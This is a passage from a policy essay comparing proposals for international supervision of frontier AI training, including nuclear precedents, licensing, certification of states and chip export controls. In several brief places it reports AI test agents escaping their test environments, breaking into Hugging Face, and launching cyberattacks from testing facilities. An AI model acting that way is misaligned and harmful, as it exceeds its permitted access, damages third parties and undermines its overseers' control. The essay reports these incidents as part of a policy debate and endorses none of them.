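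The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held the veto that the report proposed to limit. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947, the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949. Two months earlier, President Truman had announced that the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

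The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when this would benefit humanity. The history supports this only weakly, because the Baruch Plan's failure had several other causes. Zaidi and Dafoe call it "overdetermined": the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the US administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko's less intrusive plan failed too. A safer conclusion is that great powers will closely examine who votes on punishments and who has to disarm first.

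AI also differs from the nuclear technology of 1946 in that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled and paid for early nuclear development, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. Baruch's authority would have taken over from governments, but an AI authority would have to command companies or replace them.

### What the AI proposals would let a body do

The later proposal most like Baruch's authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory with the sole right to train models above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its scientists would work in separate groups on machines cut off from the internet, and would agree not to join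 similar projects after they left. They would first try to build models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe, and would move on only if they succeeded. Member states would share the benefits.

MAGIC would have less power over other developers than its monopoly suggests. Its member states would order cloud companies on their territory to block any training run above the threshold, and would check that other members were doing the same. One version adds a lower threshold, above which developers would face audits and reporting duties, also imposed by their national authorities. The consortium would command only its own staff, so the proposal combines direct authority inside one laboratory with authority based on host-state consent everywhere else.

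*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would leave training to companies but put government testers over them. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Developers would also have to pass audits of their security and management. The proposal's summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development" if the risks are unacceptable. But in the detailed recommendations, the institutes judge the risk, while states make sure the developer pauses and bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement.

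The institutes are also national bodies. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. Only American testers could then run those tests on an American developer's models, and foreigners would have to trust the American government's verdict on its own leading company.

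The MIRI team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further on licensing and access. Developers would need approval from the coalition's authorities for all but the smallest training runs below the ban threshold, and inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the system.

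*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) divides the powers differently. It describes a verification authority that employs its own inspectors and classes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations. An agreement would let these companies keep serving existing models to customers but forbid research that advances the most capable models. The inspectors would deal with the companies, but they would monitor them rather than give them orders.

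*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limiting training for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for raising the limit. One possible condition is approval by a council of AI safety experts. Such a council would constrain states more than developers, and Finke expects some resistance because a government may weigh the risks differently and see the council as a limit on its sovereignty.

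Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, has since moved towards a more conventional design. In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, he called for an international ban on superintelligence that each country would enforce at home, with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that stay out. The article does not propose a central laboratory.

### A stop order from start to finish

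Suppose a treaty gives an international body the strongest of these powers, and a developer applies to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the cluster performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and should finish in two weeks, but it keeps running after that.

| Step | What happens | Help needed from a state |
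|---|---|---|
| Licence | The body approves the run and its size | A law that forbids large runs without a licence |
| Monitoring | Inspectors and meters record the computation | Visas, rights of entry and permission to install equipment |
| Finding | On day 16 the record reaches 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the run still going | None |
| Order | The body tells the developer to stop | None to send the order, but a law must make it binding |
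| Court | The developer refuses, and the body asks a local court to enforce the order | A court willing to do so |
| Stop | Officers enter the data centre, or the power company cuts the supply | Police and control of the grid |
| Penalty | The body fines the developer | Courts wherever the developer has money, if it does not pay |

The host state can pass the law and admit the inspectors when it joins, before anyone knows which developer will break the rules, but courts and police have to act in each particular case.

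Direct authority could turn back into host-state consent if the host state's courts may reconsider whether a limit is sensible or the risk serious, because the host state would then be deciding the matter again. The decision remains with the international body if judges check only that the order is genuine, as national courts in the EU do with fines imposed by the European Commission.

Speed also matters, because each day of argument adds 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the model. If the case takes ten days, the run reaches about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.8 times what the licence allowed, and by then the developer may have the model it wanted. A court could avoid this by ordering a halt at once and hearing the arguments afterwards. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from the latest copy if they won. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the idle cluster would cost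 $4.8 million a day, which the body could repay. Compensating a developer for losing its lead over a competitor would be harder.

If a developer rents its chips, an international body can sometimes avoid a confrontation by ordering the cloud company to switch them off. The cloud company has less reason than the developer to break the law for the sake of the model. This does not work if the developer owns the data centre. Enforcement is harder still if the developer is a government laboratory, because the police would have to act against their own government.

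Companies would probably obey most orders without police enforcement. A company that could lose its licence and see its directors prosecuted has good reason to obey, but only as long as it expects the host state to back the order.

### Why reach past the host state?

Direct supervision is manageable because few organisations can train a leading model. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to do so. An international body could know 30 developers individually and keep staff at each, much as the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. This would become harder as the threshold for supervision fell and more developers came under it.

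Developers also hold the evidence of their systems' failures. Drawing on her work as an AI auditor, August (2026) observes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that what outsiders learn about these failures generally depends on the developers' goodwill. She cites OpenAI's test agents, which escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By her account, internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. Scholefield and colleagues note that developers may also have a conflict of interest when they design tests that could make their own products look dangerous.

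A body with a right to see the developer's records would not have to wait for the developer to inform a ministry and the ministry to pass the information on. But this argument shows only that somebody needs power over developers. A national regulator could demand the same records, and August's own remedies are duties that each country would adopt for itself: registration of the most advanced models, legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent audits that cover test environments.

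The case for an international body therefore depends mainly on whether host states can be trusted to supervise their own AI companies. A leading company may bring its government tax revenue, military technology and an advantage over rivals. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put great effort into meeting the conditions for lifting a limit, regardless of what the conditions were meant to achieve. A government that also wants the limit lifted is a poor check on them. Even officials acting in good faith may believe that their own company is more careful than its foreign competitors and deserves the benefit of the doubt.

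With direct authority, the international body can ask the developer for its records before host-state officials have decided whether they want to know what they show.

Direct authority could appeal even to governments that want to protect their leading AI companies. The United States and China have little reason to trust each other's regulators to report on domestic companies. Each might accept direct international oversight of its own developers in exchange for the same oversight of the other's. I find this the most persuasive argument for direct authority, because it holds even if every government trusts its own regulator.

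Baruch's argument that a monopoly makes cheating obvious is less convincing for AI. MAGIC would make every large training run outside the consortium illegal, so nobody would need to judge whether a particular one was dangerous. But inspectors would still have to distinguish training from the everyday use of existing models, which MAGIC would allow.

### Concentrated power and weak democratic control

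A body with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI would hold something that many governments and companies badly want, and no rival could match a faction that captured it. The MIRI team concedes that its own draft treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although it thinks the present course is riskier. Baruch wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a single site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though the network would be less secure. Dispersal gives less protection with AI than with uranium, because a thief needs to copy a model from only one site.

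A better remedy is to keep supervision and development apart. A body can license and inspect training runs without carrying out its own. Scholefield and colleagues would hold an international research institute to the same limits and audits as a company. The supervisor could then stop developers from building a system without being free to build it itself. It would lose the technical lead that Baruch thought essential, and would have to find other ways to keep its staff expert.

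The lack of democratic control is harder to put right. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil write that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. They describe world leaders and AI experts deciding that an innovation is safe and beneficial, but many world leaders do not face free elections, and nobody elects the experts. MAGIC's supporters can reply that a handful of companies make these decisions now, and that open membership would at least give other countries a say. The point about companies is fair, but a parliament can change the law that governs a company in its own country, while it cannot change a treaty on its own.

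Voting rules could help. *International AI Institutions* leaves open whether a new body should decide by consensus or simple majority. Requiring consensus would let a host state block any stop order against its own developer, while requiring only a simple majority of all members could let countries with no AI industry shut down everyone else's. The MIRI draft's Executive Council begins with two members, so each can block orders against its own companies unless the other can act alone.

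A host state could instead abstain when the body votes on a developer from its territory. Article 27 of the UN Charter is a precedent, since it makes a party to a dispute abstain from some Security Council votes. In a council of two, though, the host state's main rival would then decide alone, so the rule needs a larger council. States could also set the general limits themselves by a large majority and leave individual orders to a small professional board. Gromyko's 1946 concession on routine control was roughly a step toward this arrangement.

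### The right to appeal

A developer that receives a stop order also needs somewhere to challenge it. The UN learned this from its sanctions lists. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and states froze his assets. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation imposing the freeze, as it applied to him, because it violated his rights to be heard and to effective judicial review. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

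Judicial review is a practical requirement as well as a matter of fairness, because national courts may refuse to carry out an international order that no independent judge has examined. An international AI body would need a tribunal that has technical staff, can see secret evidence and can hear a case within days. The training run should stay paused until the tribunal rules, or a developer could finish its model while the appeal was pending.

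### Capture by industry

Many of the people who understand the largest training runs work for the companies an international body would supervise. The body would have to recruit some of them, and they might hope to return to those companies later. Companies would also have a single office to lobby, and might persuade it to be lenient or to set licence conditions that only the largest developers could meet. Finke sees some interests trying to have a limit lifted too soon and others trying to keep it after it has stopped being useful.

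The usual precautions against industry influence are waiting periods before officials can join the industry, published reasons for decisions, and funding that does not depend on licence fees. Scholefield and colleagues also report a proposal to leave routine audits to private firms and have public-sector testers with security clearance test for the most serious risks. National regulators face the same lobbying, often from a company that their own government wants to succeed, so an international body might do better. But it would be further from the journalists and legislators who tend to notice when a regulator grows too friendly with an industry.

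### No international police force

None of these reforms would give the body a police force. Finke assumes that great powers would comply with an agreement mainly to protect their reputations, but that is a weak incentive if they think superintelligence is within reach.

Finke also mentions a technical alternative, in which the signatories hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. If the international body held such keys, it could stop a run without sending anyone to the data centre. But the host state would first have to allow the locks, and the body would gain the power to shut down a large part of an industry, which would worsen the problem of concentrated power. Finke hopes for infrastructure of this kind but does not assume it.

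An international body could also put pressure on suppliers. As Miotti notes in Persuasion, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. A body with authority over these three companies could deny future chips to a disobedient developer almost anywhere. It could not stop the developer from using chips it already had, and it would need cooperation from the suppliers' governments instead of the developer's.

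## The case for certifying states and controlling market access

A government that turns inspectors away may still care about losing foreign customers and suppliers. Aviation and banking regulators have relied on that concern for decades, and some plans for AI would do the same. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether each state regulates its developers adequately, and other states restrict trade with states that fail.

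*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave them to regulate individual developers.

### From a minimum standard to a trade restriction

The IAIO would first develop minimum standards with national regulators, companies and researchers. Each state would write the standards into its own law and set up a regulator to apply them. The IAIO would then assess the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certify the state if both were good enough.

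Trager and colleagues suggest standards built on three licences. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to tell the regulator in advance how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which machines, and someone would have to evaluate the risks. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. Their operators would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse to serve those without a licence.

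Since 1,000 chips need about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the suggested thresholds for models and data centres are fairly consistent with each other. Regulators would still have to watch for developers who try to split a training run among several smaller sites.

The certificate gets its value from trade. Members would admit AI products only if the IAIO had certified every state in the supply chain. The rule could apply to a car designed with the help of AI as well as to a chatbot. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

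Sanctions are often weak because each government would rather let another bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading freely with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government would have to organise others to prevent it. However, a state with a very large market might leave. The remaining members would then have to cut off trade with it or drop the rule, and they would be tempted to drop the rule.

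Certifying states differs from both inspection agreements and direct authority. Developers answer only to their own government, and a state can decline to join without breaking any promise, but it then faces restricted market access. The IAIO needs no power to enter a data centre in California or Shenzhen, which reduces the risk that foreign inspectors will carry away trade secrets. Smaller countries without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, though they would still impose any penalties themselves.

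Certification could also start quickly, because members would enforce it through their own trade laws and would not have to grant the IAIO special powers by treaty. Even if states want a treaty, it need not take years. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month in 1944.

### Aviation audits

The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. It audits each state's oversight of its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and publishes how well the state complies with ICAO standards. The power to ground aircraft belongs to national regulators rather than ICAO. The most important of these regulators is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has run its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities since 1992.

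When a country fails the FAA's safety assessment, the FAA can keep that country's airlines out of the United States, but it usually freezes their service instead. After Mexico failed in May 2021, its airlines could keep their existing American routes but not open new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers, but they could still add flights to Mexico. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

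The FAA had faulted the Mexican regulator rather than any particular airline, but the airlines lost the business. This is hard on a careful company in a badly regulated country, but it also gives that company a reason to lobby for a stronger regulator, which few companies otherwise do.

Thailand's case shows how one audit can prompt several governments to act. After ICAO found serious faults in Thailand's aviation safety oversight in early 2015, Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai airlines within weeks, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

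Trager and colleagues report that accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew enormously. Audits can explain only part of this improvement, because ICAO did not begin auditing all its members until 1999. By then, jet engines, radar and better training had already made flying much safer.

### Lists of states with weak financial controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has even less formal power than ICAO. It publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and assesses whether countries have adopted them. It also judges whether the rules work in practice, using 11 intended outcomes such as the successful prosecution of money launderers. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to judge regulators by results in a similar way.

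Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the task force asks other countries to take measures against them. Foreign banks often respond to a grey-listing with extra checks or by doing less business in the country, although the task force does not ask for sanctions at that stage. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

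Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that 76 per cent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. These figures describe laws as written, and the task force acknowledged in 2022 that many countries still had trouble putting them into practice. Nobody can measure well how much money criminals launder. An AI regime could have the same gap between law and practice if states copied the licensing rules into law and then approved every application.

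North Korea and Iran have spent years on the black list without changing enough to leave it. Both governments were willing, for other reasons, to accept isolation. The lists work best on countries that want foreign investment and have no strong reason to keep the banned practice.

### Access to customers and access to models

For AI, governments could withhold customers, finished models or chips.

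*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose withholding customers from AI developers that don't meet safety conditions. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to pool their markets. A developer could sell there only if it accepted testing before release and independent audits. The importing governments could impose these conditions without permission from the developer's host state. Unlike Trager and colleagues, LaForge and Orr would set conditions for companies, so a careful American developer could qualify even if the United States had no suitable law.

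A developer's willingness to comply to keep its customers depends on what the coalition demands. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, including $15 billion in the coalition's markets. If tests and audits cost $200 million, it will almost certainly pay for them. If the coalition demands that it stop at a compute limit its rivals ignore, the company may expect to fall behind everywhere, and it could rationally give up the $15 billion to protect the other $35 billion. Controlling market access is therefore a good way to obtain safety tests but a much weaker way to limit training, unless the limit also binds the company's rivals.

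Importing countries would suffer too, because their companies would lose access to the banned models. Brookings points out that no middle power can match the United States or China in every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and recommends that middle powers keep their joint efforts modest. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, goes further, arguing that advocates of AI safety should focus on these countries' national interests instead of global governance. The two can overlap, since a country that depends on foreign models benefits from knowing whether they are safe.

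An import ban would also have to be lawful. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect safety or essential security, provided they are not disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues are less certain that the rules allow restrictions based on how a product was made. A car designed by an uncertified model may be identical to one designed without it, so the importing country could not easily claim that the car itself was dangerous.

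Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would restrict access to the AI models themselves. His July 2026 article in the Financial Times proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would set safety standards and analyse the risks of new systems. Countries would join by committing to its rules, and their companies would undergo regular audits and certification in return for reliable access to advanced AI. The forum could also supervise the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race. Altman suggests starting with the countries at the June 2026 G7 summit. At that summit, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, the Canadian prime minister compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

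The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes the plan as using access to "models and markets" as leverage, but the article offers only access to models and doesn't mention excluding anyone from a market. The difference matters because American companies and the American government control the models. The US order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 had already shown foreign customers how quickly they could lose access. Altman's forum would make access more predictable for them and give them a reason to obey its rules, but they would have nothing to withhold if an American laboratory broke those rules.

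ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026) describes a tension between Altman's wish to spread the benefits of AI and the central role he gives Washington. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. Altman warns that without global standards, countries may have to impose harsh restrictions on their own.

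### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency includes a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, to give other countries a reason to accept the agency's safeguards. The agreement's members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that came into compliance later could start buying again. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from supplying nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards.

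The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors make random checks for smuggling.
3. New chips carry security features. One would test a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal, since a chip 1,000 km further away must take at least 6.7 milliseconds longer. Another would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a fresh certificate.
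4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the safeguards.

Few governments control market access. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the home of the companies that matter, so an agreement among these five could affect every country. The five would also have to stay united, and American policy shows how easily other aims can interfere. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A government that sells exceptions may find it hard to refuse them to a friendly state that has not been certified.

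Belfield admits that an embargo also encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into training with less compute. It could look like a club of rich countries rationing a technology, and Gulf states that buy many chips but regulate little might resent it. China might see the agreement as one more hostile act, although Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access.

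Belfield also argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because each generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. This is true in a race for the best model, but it does not help much with enforcing a fixed limit on training runs, because old chips can exceed the limit too. A developer that owned 100,000 chips when the embargo began could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a month's work on those chips will be worth eight times as much after two years, minus any loss from broken chips. An embargo does not stop a developer from using the chips it already has. Chips that need regular certificates to keep running would solve this problem, but only for hardware sold after the third phase.

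### Can a coalition press the leading states?

These levers are strongest against a country that hopes to attract data centres with lax rules. Belfield calls this a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Such a country needs imported chips and foreign customers, and a coalition could deny it both. If the leading AI states agreed on a limit, certification could be a good way to stop developers from avoiding the limit by moving elsewhere.

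The United States is much harder to press, since it designs most of the chips, hosts many of the leading developers and has a huge market of its own. The money-laundering precedent is not encouraging. In 2016 the FATF's assessors rated the United States non-compliant with rules on identifying companies' owners, but the FATF never put it on its grey or black list. Failing a few recommendations does not normally lead to listing, and membership does not prevent it, since the FATF has grey-listed its own members Turkey and South Africa. But whether banks would avoid New York if the United States were listed is untested.

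Aviation offers a better example for the coalition. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator followed the next day. The FAA still considered it safe and did not ground it until 13 March. Europe then did its own review and let the aircraft return two months after the Americans did. Large markets can reject a product that the leading state has approved. But they acted after two disasters, against a manufacturer that needed foreign buyers and whose product could not land abroad without permission.

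American allies also have leverage as suppliers, because the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips. Forethought discusses a bargain in which these allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to its best AI. But the United States might break its promise once it no longer needs the chips. One suggested answer is to give allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres. Forethought presents this as an idea for a much later stage, when the world has understood what is at stake. It is hard to imagine a US government agreeing to it before then, and several of these allies rely on American military protection.

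China has less to lose from a Western market ban, since its developers have a vast domestic market and export controls have given it years to prepare for a chip shortage. Certification can reward the two leading states for making an agreement they want, but it probably cannot force either of them to make one.

### Models that nobody sells abroad

An import ban restricts products, but a developer can train a dangerous model without selling it. It might use the model only for its own research, or give it only to its own government. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, so a model can harm foreigners before it has any customers.

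Unlike a ban on particular products, certifying states helps to control models that are never sold. The standards would require a licence for every large training run, whether or not the developer meant to sell the result. If a state let an unlicensed run go ahead, it could lose its certificate, and all its AI exporters would then suffer, including those that had no part in the run. But the IAIO would first have to learn of the run, and its main source of information would be the national regulator that had failed to stop it.

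When a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, there is no importer or customs declaration, and a government could enforce a ban only against its own users. A developer could also use an uncertified model to write training data for a certified one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls will need further development.

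Controlling market access also works slowly. Mexico and Thailand took years to recover their aviation ratings. That pace suits rebuilding a regulator, but a training run may last only a few weeks. The national regulator can order a halt within that time if it wants to, whereas a foreign market ban would take effect long after the model was finished.

### Military AI

Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, leaving out systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that companies do most advanced AI development, citing estimates for 2022 of about $47 billion in private American investment against about $3 billion from the US government. They also expect arms control to be slow and do not want civilian rules to wait for it. Experience with civilian monitoring might later make military agreements easier.

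This makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it leaves a gap in any limit on training. A large language model can write software for a bank or an army, and the training run may look the same in both cases. A government that wanted to exceed the limit could place the project under its defence ministry, which might hire the same engineers and use the same data centre.

Nuclear safeguards have a narrower exemption. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-weapon military use, such as a submarine reactor, but it must first make an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency covering the time and circumstances of the withdrawal. A similar rule for AI could require a state to declare how many chips its armed forces use, but not what they train on them.

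The two levers also differ in their effect on military projects. An import ban does not affect a model that an army keeps to itself. An embargo on chips to an uncertified state would restrict its army as well as its companies, since both need the same hardware. A certified state, however, can import chips freely, and its government may pass them on to a military laboratory that the standards do not cover.

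## The case against an international supervisor

Inspection agreements, direct authority and certification all give an international body some part in supervising large training runs. Critics think it should have none. Some think supporters of a supervisor have misread nuclear history, others that a supervisor would itself do damage, and others that states could limit training better without one. Several still want strict rules for AI.

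### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche criticized the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in detail in a September 2026 Foreign Affairs article, which Minval carried in Russian. They argue that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI. Governments built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies build AI for profit, and faster than governments can regulate it. AI is also spreading into almost every industry, while nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses. They add that no event comparable to Hiroshima has turned fear of AI into political action.

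Afina and Lewis (2023) stress in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can trace, whereas AI is essentially software, which people can copy and adapt.

This objection is strong against plans to control finished models but weaker against a limit on training, because at that stage there is no model to copy and the developer needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several treat the supply of advanced chips as the counterpart of bomb material.

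Governments may be able to rely on control over compute for only a few years. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 of the same chips four years from now, and many more organisations could afford those.

A supervisor's limits on AI could also hold back its many beneficial uses. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn warn that the nuclear comparison draws too much attention to weapons and too little to prosperity. The world gives up little by restricting highly enriched uranium, because most power reactors don't need it, but a limit on AI training could delay useful medicines or scientific tools. Researchers can try to estimate the delay, but deciding how much benefit to give up for a lower chance of catastrophe requires a judgment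 about acceptable risk.

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, draws the opposite conclusion from the role of private firms. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he asks why governments leave AI companies almost unregulated when one company's head compares the most powerful AI to weaponisable nuclear material. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the comparison has serious faults, since armed forces guard nuclear weapons while AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. Gibbons still wants binding rules for every developer, because company executives answer to investors and have no democratic mandate.

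The objection that there has been no shared disaster is harder to answer. Panda and LaRoche point out that models from several companies have escaped their test environments, but that these incidents caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* notes that the United States founded the Federal Reserve after a financial panic and the Securities and Exchange Commission during the Great Depression. Supporters of an agency can reply that states founded the IAEA in 1957, a time that Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls a tense phase of the Cold War. So rivals can create an inspectorate without trusting each other, though they founded the IAEA twelve years after Hiroshima.

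An AI disaster might not unite governments. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would close itself off after a major AI incident rather than share what had happened.

Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, and that governments should consider such fears step by step as evidence arrived. Panda and LaRoche think it is too dangerous to wait for an AI catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Better evidence could narrow this disagreement. There is more evidence now, but incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in do not show that AI could kill everyone. Even people who agree on the evidence can disagree about how much governments should need before restricting an industry.

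Panda and LaRoche also doubt that inspectors deserve so much credit for nuclear restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, and today nine do. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early programmes under intense American pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to build the bomb and did. This is a serious warning for AI, because no stronger power could press the United States or China as Washington pressed Taiwan.

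The history doesn't show that inspections were useless, though. Governments need to know whom to press, and safeguards provided better information about this after the reforms of the 1990s. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful because it fails, since we then learn that a nuclear policy won't work for AI.

### Harm a supervisor could do

International supervision could protect the large companies it is supposed to restrain, because compliance would take up a larger share of their smaller competitors' revenue. If licences, audits and monitoring cost each company $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while one with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 per cent.

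The level of the limit matters more than these costs. GPT-4 took roughly twenty times the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Under such a limit, newcomers could not lawfully train a model of comparable size, which would entrench the leading companies if they could keep selling their older models. A limit above today's largest training runs would have the opposite effect, because the leaders would have to stop there while others caught up. The treaty could therefore reduce that risk through the limit it sets and its rules for older models.

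Countries that are behind in AI have the same worry as smaller companies. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged American laboratories to pace their progress, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead as unfair.

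Inspectors could also carry secrets from one developer to another. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and expects ideas to leak from a guarded AI project too. If he is right, inspectors would add to an existing problem, though how much is an open question.

Testing can also be dangerous. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's leading systems have launched cyberattacks from inside the testing environments of the UK AI Security Institute. An international body that brought dangerous models together for testing would take on the same risk, though one that only measured training compute would not need to run the models.

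Slow decisions create another hazard. The Mint article argues that societies adapt best to gradual improvement. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release could cause chaos. The article is about restricting finished models. Under a limit on training, nobody would have the stronger models unless some laboratory were exempt, but developers could still accumulate chips. If the largest run they could afford grew fourfold a year, they would be able to train with sixteen times as much compute when a fixed two-year limit ended. The supervisor could raise the limit gradually, with tests at each level, but that would not help if the treaty collapsed.

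Inspections could also give false assurance. Let p be the probability, before an inspection, that a state is hiding a forbidden run, and d the probability that inspectors would find it. If inspectors never raise false alarms, the probability that a hidden run exists after they report finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 10 per cent and d at 60 per cent, a clean report lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. If d is only 10 per cent, the probability falls to 9 per cent, so governments have learned very little from the inspection. They would be worse off than before if they treated the report as proof and cut back their own intelligence work. A supervisor could reduce this danger by publishing an estimate of d for runs of different sizes. Even with that estimate, governments would have to decide whether a 4 per cent chance is acceptable.

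### National regulation

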